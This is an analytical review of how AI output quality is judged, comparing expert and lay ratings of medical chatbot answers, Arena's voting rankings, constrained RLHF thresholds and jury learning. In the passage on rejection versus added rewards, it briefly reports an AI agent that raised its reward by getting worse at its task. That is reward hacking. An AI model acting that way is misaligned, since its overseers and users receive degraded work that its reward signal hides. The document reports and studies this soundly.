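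Experts and users can also disagree about quality because they have different alternatives in mind. For *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 patients in China who had used chatbots for advice on type 2 diabetes. On ten-point scales, the patients gave an average of 9.1 for convenience and 8.1 for general satisfaction, but only 5.1 for psychological support.

The patients also reported 784 questions they had asked. Seven physicians, five of them specialists in endocrinology or metabolic disorders, scored four models' answers to 66 of them. The answers averaged 99 out of 120 points on factual questions and 88 on guidance about medication. In interviews, the physicians worried about what the answers left out. One recalled an answer about metformin, a common diabetes drug, that played down the need to stop taking it before a scan with contrast dye.

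Chen and colleagues concluded that patients compare AI with having no information, while physicians compare it with adequate clinical care. Suppose having no information is worth 2 points to a patient, the AI's answer 6, and adequate care 8. The patient sees a gain of 4 and the physician sees a shortfall of 2, although they agree on all three values. For someone who can't get an appointment, the patient's comparison is the relevant one. But a wrong answer about a dose can be worse than no answer, and the patient may not know the answer is wrong.

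The study can't show how much of the difference comes from these comparisons, because the patients described their general experience while the physicians scored particular answers from models that are now old, including GPT-4-turbo. Both groups found the emotional support poor and wanted physicians to make the final decisions on treatment.

In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026) asked 275 Australian consumers, but no experts, to compare the same two summaries of a medical consultation, one written by an AI and the other by a clinician. The consumers strongly preferred the AI's summary for quality, empathy and usefulness, and did little better than chance at guessing which one the AI had written. The survey tested only one pair of summaries, and 71% of participants had a university degree, so the result may not hold for patients who struggle with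 reading.

In the same survey, 68% said they would rather have an AI summary than none, and 88% would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed it first. Users who are allowed to decide may therefore choose to have experts check the text.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

Arena, a public website previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by the votes of anyone who wants to take part. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it. A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or rejects both, and the site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also choose which models to compare, but votes don't count towards the ranking if the visitor already knows the models' names.

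Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to score whole AI models instead of single answers, according to its *FAQ*. Each model gets one score based on all its contests, so Arena can rank models that have never been compared directly. If model X beats Y 60% of the time, its odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. If Y beats Z equally often, the formula puts the odds of X beating Z at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance.

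A single score hides differences between kinds of work. If model Y is better at law and model Z at poetry, their overall ranking depends on how many visitors ask about each subject. Arena therefore also publishes rankings for categories such as coding and mathematics.

Voters may also favour a style, such as longer answers, whichever model produces it. Arena can correct for this by adding a term to the formula:

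P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + b × d)))

Here d is the difference in style, such as length, and b measures how strongly voters respond to it. Arena estimates b together with the models' scores and ranks the models by their scores alone. A model that wins only because it writes more will lose its advantage. But some voters choose a longer answer because it explains more, and the correction removes part of that advantage too. So even people who build a ranking from users' votes have to decide which of the voters' reasons should count.

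This system's makers start from the idea that AI is for people to use. In *Chatbot Arena*, a 2024 presentation, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction the ultimate measure. In a later post, LMArena argued that unpaid visitors vote out of real interest and can skip a vote when they aren't sure. It added that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so developers can't prepare their models for them in advance. In its FAQ, LMArena defends opening the site to everyone by saying that good evaluations reflect "lived experience, not just expert opinion".

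Arena's best feature is that visitors ask their own questions. The answers are usually for them, so they know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had to guess what users wanted. But unlike Aristotle's guest, who judged the feast after eating it, an Arena visitor can vote as soon as the answers appear, before cooking the recipe or sending the letter. Visitors also choose to take part, so they don't represent users in general. And Arena earns money by selling evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, and those companies have reasons to try to influence the votes.

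LMArena described its ranking as a guide to which models people prefer. Condorcet's conditions don't need to hold for that purpose, because voters aren't trying to find a correct answer. But they matter to someone who uses the ranking to choose a model for medical advice.

### The pinch, the cause and the cure

Dewey held that the wearer is the authority on whether a shoe pinches. He conceded that the wearer may not know why it pinches or how to fix it, and he left the remedy to the shoemaker. He wanted experts to discover the facts and the public to judge what those facts meant for their common concerns.

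A defender of users can accept this and still hold that users should decide whether the repair worked. If the shoe still pinches, the shoemaker hasn't fixed the problem, even if every other shoemaker admires the work. In the same way, a patient's confusion is enough to show that a discharge letter needs more work, even if the patient can't say which sentence is at fault. A comprehension test can then show whether the new version is better.

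This reply works less well when developers train directly on users' votes. If readers vote against an answer because its medical terms confuse them, a model can win their votes by explaining the terms or by leaving out the difficult part. Both changes remove the confusion, and developers can't tell from the votes alone which one a good physician would have chosen.

Users don't notice some harms. Chen and colleagues use the term "fluency illusion" for the way polished language can make content seem more authoritative than it is. A patient who reads a clear, friendly answer about metformin has no reason to suspect that it leaves out a warning about scans, and may learn of the warning only after the scan.

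## The case for dividing authority between experts and users

A third view treats quality as several properties and gives experts and users authority only over those each can judge. Experts decide whether an output is accurate and safe, and users decide whether it is clear and useful. For example, a patient may not notice that an answer about metformin lacks a warning, but her physician can only guess whether she understood the rest.

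*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) divides the quality of health answers into accuracy, safety and usefulness. Usefulness includes whether the intended readers can understand the language and whether the answer addresses their question. An answer that leaves out a dangerous side effect is unsafe, while one that leaves out helpful background is only less useful. It usually takes an expert to tell these omissions apart, so experts have some say over which ones are left to users to judge.

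### Evidence and authority

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) gives a philosophical basis for the division. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. Coyne argues that raters can do three jobs. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for, in which case the developer may overrule them freely. They can provide evidence about a fact. Or they can have authority, so that their choice counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

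A physician who calls a dose dangerous is giving evidence, and medical training makes that evidence good. A patient's report that a letter confused her is also evidence, about something nobody else can observe directly. Raters can give evidence more easily than they can gain authority. Coyne doubts that a single rater ever has authority, but thinks a representative group might if the developer agrees to be bound by the group's choices.

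These roles call for different procedures. If physicians are describing the same fact, disagreement suggests that some of them are wrong, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to settle it. But disagreement among users about how formal a chatbot should be may accurately reflect their different preferences. Coyne therefore advises developers to split ratings into separate dimensions and collect each in the way that suits it.

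Under a stricter version of this view, developers wouldn't rely on either group's opinion where they could measure the result. They would test whether patients understood a discharge letter instead of asking whether it was clear. To find out whether a piece of advice was safe, they would track what happened to patients who followed it, and wouldn't rely on physicians' impressions. Opinions would count only where nobody could measure the result in time. But someone would still have to choose which results to measure and how to weigh them. Measuring both survival and nausea, for example, doesn't show which matters more.

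### Three answers, four rules

Suppose experts score three answers to a medical question for accuracy, and users score the same answers for clarity, both out of 10.

| Answer | Accuracy (experts) | Clarity (users) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 7.0 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| C | 8 | 6.5 | 7.25 |

A wins if only the experts' scores count. B wins on the users' scores alone and also on the plain average, where its lead in clarity outweighs its errors. If the developer instead sets a threshold, removing every answer that scores below 7 for accuracy and then choosing the clearest of the rest, B drops out and C beats A.

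A weighted average could pick C too, but only if accuracy had between about 56% and 60% of the weight. B would win below that range and A above it. A weighted average also requires someone to decide how many points of clarity make up for a point of accuracy, whereas a threshold only requires experts to say where an answer becomes unacceptable.

Whoever sets the threshold can still choose the winner without changing any ratings. C wins at any threshold above 6 and up to 8, but B qualifies again at 6, and only A qualifies at 8.5.

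### Keeping the scores apart

The simplest way to divide authority is to ask each group different questions and report the results separately. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), patients rated answers for comprehensibility, trustworthiness and emotional tone, while medical professionals rated clinical accuracy, style and precision of language. Trustworthiness is an odd property to leave to patients, who can easily trust a wrong answer.

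Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, had both experts and users judge quality on a larger scale. The Google team gave 802 American adults either a chatbot that guided them step by step through preparing for a doctor's visit or a plain chatbot built on the same model. Three clinicians who didn't know the study's design reviewed 272 of the conversations. They judged 67% of those with the guided chatbot comprehensive, against 51% for the plain one, and found no significant difference in safety. In surveys after 460 conversations, 74% of the guided chatbot's users felt prepared, against 57% of the others.

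Patients and clinicians favoured the same chatbot, so a developer choosing between the two chatbots could have asked either group. But on individual conversations, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' reports and clinicians' ratings. They conclude that patients' satisfaction can't stand in for clinical quality. That is probably right, but they tested for correlations stronger than 0.30 and could have missed weaker ones. The clinicians also rated more than 90% of conversations as safe, so there was little variation in the safety ratings for patients' opinions to correlate with.

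The same study shows why the stricter version is hard to carry out. Two weeks later, the team asked participants whether their visit had gone as the chatbot led them to expect. Only 59 of those who replied had seen a clinician by then, including 13 from the plain chatbot's group. The visit matched expectations for 78% of the tool's users and 69% of the plain chatbot's users, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

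Separate scores are enough for a report on a chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, but they don't determine which answer to send when the scores conflict, or which one training should reward.

### Expert threshold, user preference

A developer who has to pick one answer can let experts rule some out and let users choose among the rest. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a ranking of models by letting clinicians' safety and accuracy scores override their own pairwise votes.

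Dai and colleagues introduced an early version for training, Safe RLHF, in 2023. According to *ProSocialAlign* (2025), Safe RLHF uses raters' preferences to train a reward model for helpfulness, and separate labels of "safe" or "harmful" to train a second model that predicts harm. The system then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit. A developer could divide authority by having experts supply the harm labels and users the preferences.

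A common way to train under such a limit is to turn it into a weight that keeps changing. With a threshold of 7 for accuracy, the algorithm rewards the model for

clarity + λ × (accuracy − 7)

and raises λ while the model's average accuracy is below 7, then lowers it once the average is above 7. Nobody has to fix the exchange rate between clarity and accuracy in advance, because the algorithm finds one that meets the threshold.

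The threshold can also be set on usefulness. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) used data that recorded separately which of two answers was safer and which was more helpful. The trained model had to be as safe as possible while closing 70% of a gap in helpfulness, a threshold the researchers chose. In the example above, setting a clarity threshold of 6 and then choosing the option with the highest accuracy also gives C.

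Requiring a minimum average accuracy score doesn't protect every user. Nine answers that score 7.5 and one that scores 2.5 average 7. To protect the person who gets the bad answer, developers need a test that each answer has to pass.

Such tests can work better in training than adding another score to the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) compared the two approaches, using the same rubric either to reject groups of the model's attempts or to add points to their reward. Rejection gave better results on both medical questions and paragraph revision. With the added points, the model gradually stopped revising the paragraphs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a similar success with an AI agent that had learned to raise its reward by getting worse at its task. The agent stopped doing this when good behaviour earned a reward only if its answers were also correct. But the method needs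 a model that already passes fairly often, because a model that fails almost every attempt gets no reward to learn from.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a veto instead. If z is an image's preference score, and v is 1 when a checker finds a known fault and 0 otherwise, the image earns

z − v × max(z, 0)

A popular image with a fault drops from, say, 2 to 0. Passing the check adds nothing to the score, so the model can't collect rewards just by passing it. This exact formula would be risky in medicine, because a safe answer that users dislike might keep its score of −1 and rank below a dangerous answer that the veto has reduced to 0. An expert veto on medical advice would need a penalty large enough to rank the dangerous answer last.

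### How reliable is a threshold?

A threshold is only as reliable as the scores near it. Suppose a single expert's score varies around an answer's true accuracy with a standard deviation of 1. Answer B, whose true accuracy is 6, will then score at least 7 about 16% of the time and win on clarity. Averaging scores from four independent experts cuts this to about 2%. But if a model writes 20 answers like B and one expert checks each of them, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pass.

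*Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) uses a threshold to test a maternal-health assistant that runs on a device without a good internet connection. An answer passed if clinicians' ratings reached 3.2 and nobody flagged a critical error, and 147 of 150 passed. Yet the clinicians' agreement on safety was only 0.04, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. Most of the ratings were high, which left little variation to agree about, so the low figure doesn't show that clinicians would miss a dangerous answer, but it also gives little reason to think they would all catch one.

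Where to draw the line is a separate problem. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues that once an answer is harmless enough, making it more harmless no longer makes people like it more. It suggests a threshold of −12 on a scale from −36 to 0, and proposes using GPT-4's preferences to find a reasonable value. That may be adequate for everyday chat, but for a drug dose it would mean using a language model's preferences to set the acceptable level of danger.

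If accuracy always came first, no threshold would be needed, but A would always win and clarity would only break ties. *SPA* (2025) puts harmlessness before helpfulness but only approximates this strict order, because it treats fully optimising harmlessness first as infeasible.

### Predicting each rater's vote

Thresholds keep different properties separate, while an older line of research kept each rater's judgments separate by predicting how that rater would judge something new. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained one language model with a separate output for each rater. The outputs shared the part of the model that processes the text, and each had a small added layer that learned one rater's habits.

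They tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech. The majority of its predicted votes matched the real majority better than the predictions of a model trained only on majority labels, scoring 59.5 against 57.3 (the score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20.5 for the majority-label model. Training 18 separate models took 158 minutes and scored only 53.5, because each model learned from one person's labels.

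The method worked less well when raters had labelled few posts. On a set of posts that 82 people had labelled for six emotions, it beat the majority model on only two of the six. Some raters had never marked a particular emotion as present, so the model had no examples of what they counted as that emotion. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues dropped the 29 least active raters, the method beat the majority model on four emotions, though by small margins. Expert panels could have the same problem, because each physician may have time for only a few dozen ratings.

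These models represent individuals, but a developer could group the predictions by physicians and patients to see where the two groups would disagree. The spread of the predicted votes also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did, so a developer could use it to decide which answers a person should check.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, asked developers to state openly whose predicted votes should count. The developer describes who should fill each of 12 seats, for example six women and six men. The system randomly draws matching raters from its dataset, predicts each one's score and averages the scores. It repeats this for 100 juries of the same make-up and returns the median jury's verdict.

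The team trained the system on 107,620 online comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the groups each rater belonged to was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. If the same is true in medicine, knowing which physician gave a rating may help predict it more than knowing only that the rater is a physician.

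Sixteen moderators of online communities then designed their own juries, which changed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions. As one would expect, the comments whose verdict changed were more contested. Pairs of raters had disagreed about them 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the other comments.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 6 out of 10, and the system predicts that physicians would give a medical answer 3 and patients would give it 8. A jury of four physicians and eight patients gives an average of 6.3, so the answer passes. Replacing one patient with a fifth physician lowers the average to 5.9, so anyone who objects to the verdict can see that changing one juror would reverse it.

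But if a jury's votes are averaged, eight patients can still outvote four physicians about a dangerous dose. A jury only divides votes between groups, so a developer who wanted to divide authority by question would need one jury for accuracy and another for clarity. Gordon and colleagues tested juries only on toxicity and left medicine to future work. They warned that a company could use a jury to avoid blame for its decisions, and proposed that companies publish who sits on it.

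### What became of the jury

Later researchers have made the predictions more accurate and the models faster to train. The model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning on every dataset tested and trained about twice as fast. Its largest gains came on a safety dataset, where raters agreed least. The method in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters into clusters by how often they agree and trains on the clusters, which worked better than training on majority labels or building a model for each rater. Because the clusters are based on ratings rather than job titles, this method could show whether physicians and patients fall into separate clusters. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) identifies estimating disagreement within particular subgroups as an important next step.

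Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applied the idea of a jury to chatbots. Each juror is a small reward model that combines shared components in the proportions that best fit one person's choices. The chatbot writes several candidate answers, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman tested this with simulated raters who held the values of different centuries, and found that both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

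Freedman's main voting rule is instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first-choice votes. This keeps near-identical answers from splitting their supporters. But in the earlier example it would never pick C. If every expert ranks the answers A, C, B and every user ranks them B, C, A, nobody puts C first, so C is removed in the first round. The group with more seats then gets its favourite. A jury that uses instant runoff can therefore reject a compromise that a threshold would select.

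In much recent work, "jury" means a panel of language models. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to score diagnoses because the team couldn't get experts to score them all. It compared the models' scores with 300 expert panel scores and found the models consistently stricter. However, adding more models isn't like adding more people. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five from the same small model raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the votes tended to be wrong in the same cases.

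A panel of models also hides the choice that jury learning was meant to expose. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated pools of raters in which the majority and the minority judged differently. An LLM judge that followed the majority could pass a test of whether it was fit to replace a human, even if it was somewhat less reliable than the humans. A judge that copied the lay raters could therefore pass in a pool of nine lay raters and one expert.

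### Who draws the boundary?

The strongest objection to dividing authority is that someone must first decide which group judges which property, and researchers don't agree on this. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* left comprehensibility and emotional tone to patients, but *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), a study of diabetes counselling, had clinicians score both clarity and empathy. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), hospital clinicians rated how easy the summaries were to understand. That makes sense if clinicians are the intended readers, but if the summaries are for patients, the clinicians are guessing how easy patients would find them.

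A developer who trains a model on what people do may still have to choose whose judgment counts. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, trained models on the kinds of replies that online communities accept, without asking anyone to rate them. But they caution that acceptance isn't endorsement or consent. What survives in a forum also depends on its moderators and on who has the time and confidence to post.

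Defenders of divided authority can reply that relying only on experts or only on users also requires someone to decide who qualifies. When a threshold or list of jurors is published, people can at least see that decision and object to it, whereas a pooled rating hides it in the data.

The objection that some properties can't be divided at all is harder to answer. One example is the tone of a letter about incurable cancer. "We will now focus on keeping you comfortable" is gentler than "treatment can no longer cure the cancer", but a patient may not realise that the two mean the same thing. Because the tone affects what the patient believes, tone can't be left to users and accuracy to experts. A physician may know from experience how often the gentle wording misleads people, and only patients know how much the blunt wording hurts.

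Literary voice is also hard to score, since a sentence may work only because of who says it and what has just happened. A critic can score a story's plot, style and characters, but improving each score separately could produce a competent story with no voice of its own.

Even for business proposals, a written list of criteria may not capture everything experts respond to. Lin and colleagues adjusted a language model to imitate nine experts, first giving it each expert's background and then adding the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria improved the model's match with one expert, made no difference for another and worsened it for seven, in one case by 13 percentage points. The experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have misremembered their reasons, and the method of adjusting the model may also be at fault.

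### Where the three views part

Someone who wants experts to decide, someone who wants users to decide and someone who wants to divide authority could agree on all of this and still choose different raters, because they expect different things to happen when people judge real work. Much of their dispute depends on six questions of fact:

- Can lay raters detect the errors that matter? If they can, users have less need of an expert threshold. If they can't, their approval says little about accuracy.
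- Does the gap between experts and lay raters come from who they are or from how they judge? If lay raters reach the experts' verdicts when they have more time or better instructions, a developer can change the procedure and keep the panel.
- Do experts and lay people have different tastes, or does one group simply have more practice? If practice makes lay readers prefer what experts prefer, Hume and Mill have a stronger case. If it doesn't, training on experts' choices may just replace one taste with another.
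- Are experts consistent enough to have authority? The two experts on an item in Jha's data disagreed half the time, and a threshold is of little use if a second expert would put the answer on the other side of it.
- Whose ratings predict later results, such as whether patients recover or students learn? The stricter version of divided authority would give the most weight to that group wherever direct measurement is too slow.
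- What does training on each group's ratings do to a model? A small bias towards confident answers may hardly matter in a single comparison, but it could matter a great deal once a model has learned to exploit it.

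## Can lay raters see the errors that matter? Evidence from medicine

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to manage a child's fever and gets a clear, friendly answer about fluids and rest. Every sentence may be true, but the answer leaves out that a baby under three months old with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A parent who doesn't know this can't notice the omission.

*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) reports how physicians assessed the answers of four chatbots. Its examples of dangerous omissions include advice on how to quit drinking that doesn't mention that alcohol withdrawal can be physically dangerous. It also gives examples of harmful recommendations, such as salty broth for a one-week-old baby or the acne drug isotretinoin for a pregnant woman. The physicians also looked for faults of presentation, including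 technical language and long answers that put the critical warning at the end.

Patients can report that an answer is too long or too technical. Whether experts need a veto over medical answers depends largely on how often patients notice the other faults.

### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people could spot errors in AI medical answers, using three experiments with 300 participants. Their 2024 paper, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, was published in the medical journal NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The team took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then rated whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe"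 or "no". Answers that most of them rated "maybe" or "no" were classed as low-accuracy, and these made up 44% of the AI answers.

In the main experiment, 96 participants each read ten questions with one answer apiece. They didn't know who had written the answers, and they imagined themselves as the patient. All the ratings below except the first are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
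|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy advice as the doctors' advice, and the difference between 3.85 and 3.68 could be due to chance. But they were stating what they would do about somebody else's problem, and people may behave differently when they are ill themselves. Trials of people using chatbots can test this more directly.

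The participants rated the low-accuracy answers a little below the high-accuracy ones, but their approval is very weak evidence that an answer is accurate. If half of an AI's answers are accurate, an answer that a participant calls valid has a 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.87) = 52% chance of being accurate, barely better than a guess. Their disapproval is more useful, because an answer they reject has a 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.05) = 72% chance of being in the low-accuracy group. However, they rejected only about one low-accuracy answer in eight.

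Collecting hundreds of lay ratings for each answer and looking for small drops in approval may not get around this, because approval also depends on things other than accuracy. Six other physicians, who judged all the answers without knowing who wrote them, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. Yet lay participants called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, against about 91% of the AI's when its two groups are weighted by size. So something other than accuracy moved approval by about ten points, while the difference between high and low accuracy moved it by eight. The doctors' replies were harder to understand, and some read like hurried notes. Length wasn't the cause, because all three sets averaged between 40 and 47 words.

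In one of the printed examples, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drain between the ribs. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. This doubtful answer sounds suitably careful to a reader who doesn't know what the operation is for.

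The physicians' sorting has weaknesses too. An answer with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" counted as low accuracy, so the group includes answers that were doubtful rather than wrong. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues found that physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers well below doctors' answers, a gap that disappeared among physicians who didn't know. Some of the lay participants' high ratings may therefore have been deserved.

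GPT-3 is also very old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for a lay reader to find.

### Errors that lay people catch

Lay people do much better in *But it sounded confident* (2026), in which 115 participants judged a chatbot's advice about everyday complaints such as heartburn and a rash. For each of the ten accurate answers, between 62% and 87% agreed that the advice was accurate. They accepted the inaccurate answers far less often. Only 22% thought the wrong advice about a rash was accurate, and 58% disagreed with it. For the inaccurate answer they recognised most easily, 76.5% disagreed.

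The most worrying result was for inaccurate advice about chest pain, where a mistake can be fatal. Of the 115 participants, 42% rejected the advice, 27% accepted it and the rest were neutral. A panel of such raters would still score this answer far below the accurate ones about chest pain, which 79% and 87% accepted. But a patient reading it alone would have a less than even chance of recognising that it was wrong.

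The two studies used different kinds of questions, which probably explains much of the difference in their results. Most adults have had heartburn or a rash and have some idea what to do about it, but few could say whether medical marijuana interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker, which was one of the HealthTap questions. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot one question, the participants in the newer study also judged several answers to the same complaint, most of them accurate, so a wrong answer could stand out by contradicting the others.

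### Two panels and three newer models

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared lay and expert ratings of more recent systems. The researchers took 30 posts from r/AskDocs, an online forum where people ask doctors questions, and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer each one. Five physicians and ten lay people then rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

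| Average rating (1 to 5) | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

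The physicians put ChatGPT clearly ahead, and their accuracy scores for the first and last models differed by 0.54 points. The lay raters trusted all three models almost equally, with only 0.15 points between the first and the last. A developer with only the trust ratings would have had little reason to choose one model over another.

The lay raters did see some differences between the models. They ranked the models in the same order as the physicians on actionability, meaning whether the advice gave clear steps to take. They reversed the order on ease of understanding, perhaps because ChatGPT's more complete answers were harder to read.

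The two panels also answered different questions. Nobody asked the lay raters whether an answer was accurate. They were told to rate trustworthiness by whether the answer sounded reliable and believable, and a wrong answer can easily sound that way. Lay raters could therefore follow their instructions correctly and still give a wrong answer a high score, so a developer would be mistaken to use that score as a sign of accuracy.

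Afolabi and colleagues also checked whether lay raters trusted the particular answers that physicians thought accurate. They did for Gemini, with a correlation of 0.47, but there was no detectable link for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12). Lay trust correlated with the physicians' scores for logical consistency more often, at 0.50 for ChatGPT and 0.45 for Gemini, although only 0.11 for Claude. That makes sense, because a reader can notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing any medicine. Potential harm did not correlate significantly with lay trust for any of the models.

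Physicians tended to rate ChatGPT's answers as less accurate (correlation −0.37) and less complete (−0.38) when lay raters found them easier. Both correlations only just pass the usual test of statistical significance. The team calculated 45 such correlations, and about two would pass by luck even if nothing were related.

Noise in the ratings also lowers all these correlations. The reliability of each panel's average, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between answers, was about 0.5. Even if the two panels had agreed perfectly apart from noise, the expected correlation would have been about √(0.49 × 0.50) = 0.49, so Gemini's 0.47 is close to the highest value one could expect. The sample was also small, with 30 answers per model, five physicians and ten lay raters (average age about 25), so there could be a moderate relationship for the other two models despite their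 near-zero correlations.

### What clinicians vote for

If lay raters miss medical errors, clinicians could be asked to compare the same pairs of answers instead. Elhassan and colleagues tested how well such votes reflect safety, using data from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate AI answers. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries cast 26,804 votes between pairs of answers from 13 models, without seeing the models' names. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria including harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or −2 meaning a failure that could mislead or harm.

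The researchers concluded that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. One of their arguments is based on the 5,168 comparisons detailed enough to analyse what predicted the vote. They measured this with pseudo-R², on which 0 means the predictors do no better than a coin toss and 1 means they predict every vote with certainty. Differences in accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551, while a set of "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) reached 0.588. Whether an answer refused to help or sent the patient to a doctor predicted almost nothing.

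Completeness is more than a matter of presentation in medicine, so this result may not mean that clinicians are swayed by presentation at least as much as by safety. The answer about a baby's fever is dangerous because it is incomplete, and HealthBench's physicians gave more of their criteria to completeness than to accuracy. The two sets of predictors also overlap heavily. Together they reached 0.731, far less than the sum of 0.551 and 0.588, so each set predicts most of what the other does. Clinicians tended to find the same answers complete, clear, accurate and harmless. Those answers may really have had all four qualities, or clinicians who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything.

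Clinicians' votes contradicted their own scores less often than the paper's title, *Preferred, Not Safer*, suggests. They voted for the answer they had scored as less accurate only 2.1% of the time, and for the one they had scored as more harmful 4.0% of the time. Elhassan and colleagues put more weight on the share of votes in which the chosen answer scored no higher than the other answer, which was 39.0% for accuracy and 46.0% for harmlessness. They describe these votes as carrying no positive safety signal.

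Nearly all of those votes are ties. If two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose between them on some other ground, and there is nothing wrong with choosing the clearer one. Leaving out the ties gives a very different picture:

| | Chosen answer scored higher | Tie | Chosen answer scored lower | Higher-scoring answer chosen, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% | 97% |
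| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 93% |

When clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they almost always voted for the more accurate answer. They may vote less carefully when they don't also score the answers, because scoring for accuracy makes a person think about accuracy. These figures also don't capture errors that a clinician missed, since the same person gave both the vote and the scores.

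The other main argument comes from the ranking of models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS came first in the clinicians' votes, yet 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second. However, the two models were almost level in the votes, as their scores of 0.82 and 0.73 imply that clinicians would prefer GPT-OSS in about 52% of direct comparisons.

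The models also faced different cases, so their failure rates are hard to compare. Clinicians found a serious fault in 89.9% of answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and in 0.5% of answers about endocrinology. A vote compares two answers to the same case, so a model that won most of its votes on electrocardiograms could still fail far more often than one that lost most of its votes on endocrinology. Electrocardiograms can't explain the difference between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because neither model had to read them, but the rest of their cases may have differed too. Across the 12 models in the paper's results table, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, although one of the paper's charts gives it as −0.61. With so few models and such different cases, neither figure shows much about how clinicians judge.

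MOOVE had no lay raters, so it can't support the suggestion by Elhassan and colleagues that expertise does nothing to protect people from fluent but bad answers. Lay voters might have chosen the less accurate answer far more than 2.1% of the time.

### Overruling a clinician's vote

To correct the ranking, Elhassan and colleagues change a clinician's vote from answer A to answer B if the clinician scored B higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then recalculate the models' Bradley–Terry scores.

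The two kinds of contradiction make up at most 6.1% of the votes, but changing those votes is enough to reorder models that are close together. Suppose model X beats model Y in 55 of 100 comparisons, which gives it a lead of ln(55/45) = 0.20. If six of its wins contradict the scores and go to Y instead, X has 49 wins and trails by 0.04. Several of the more cautious models moved up in the adjusted ranking.

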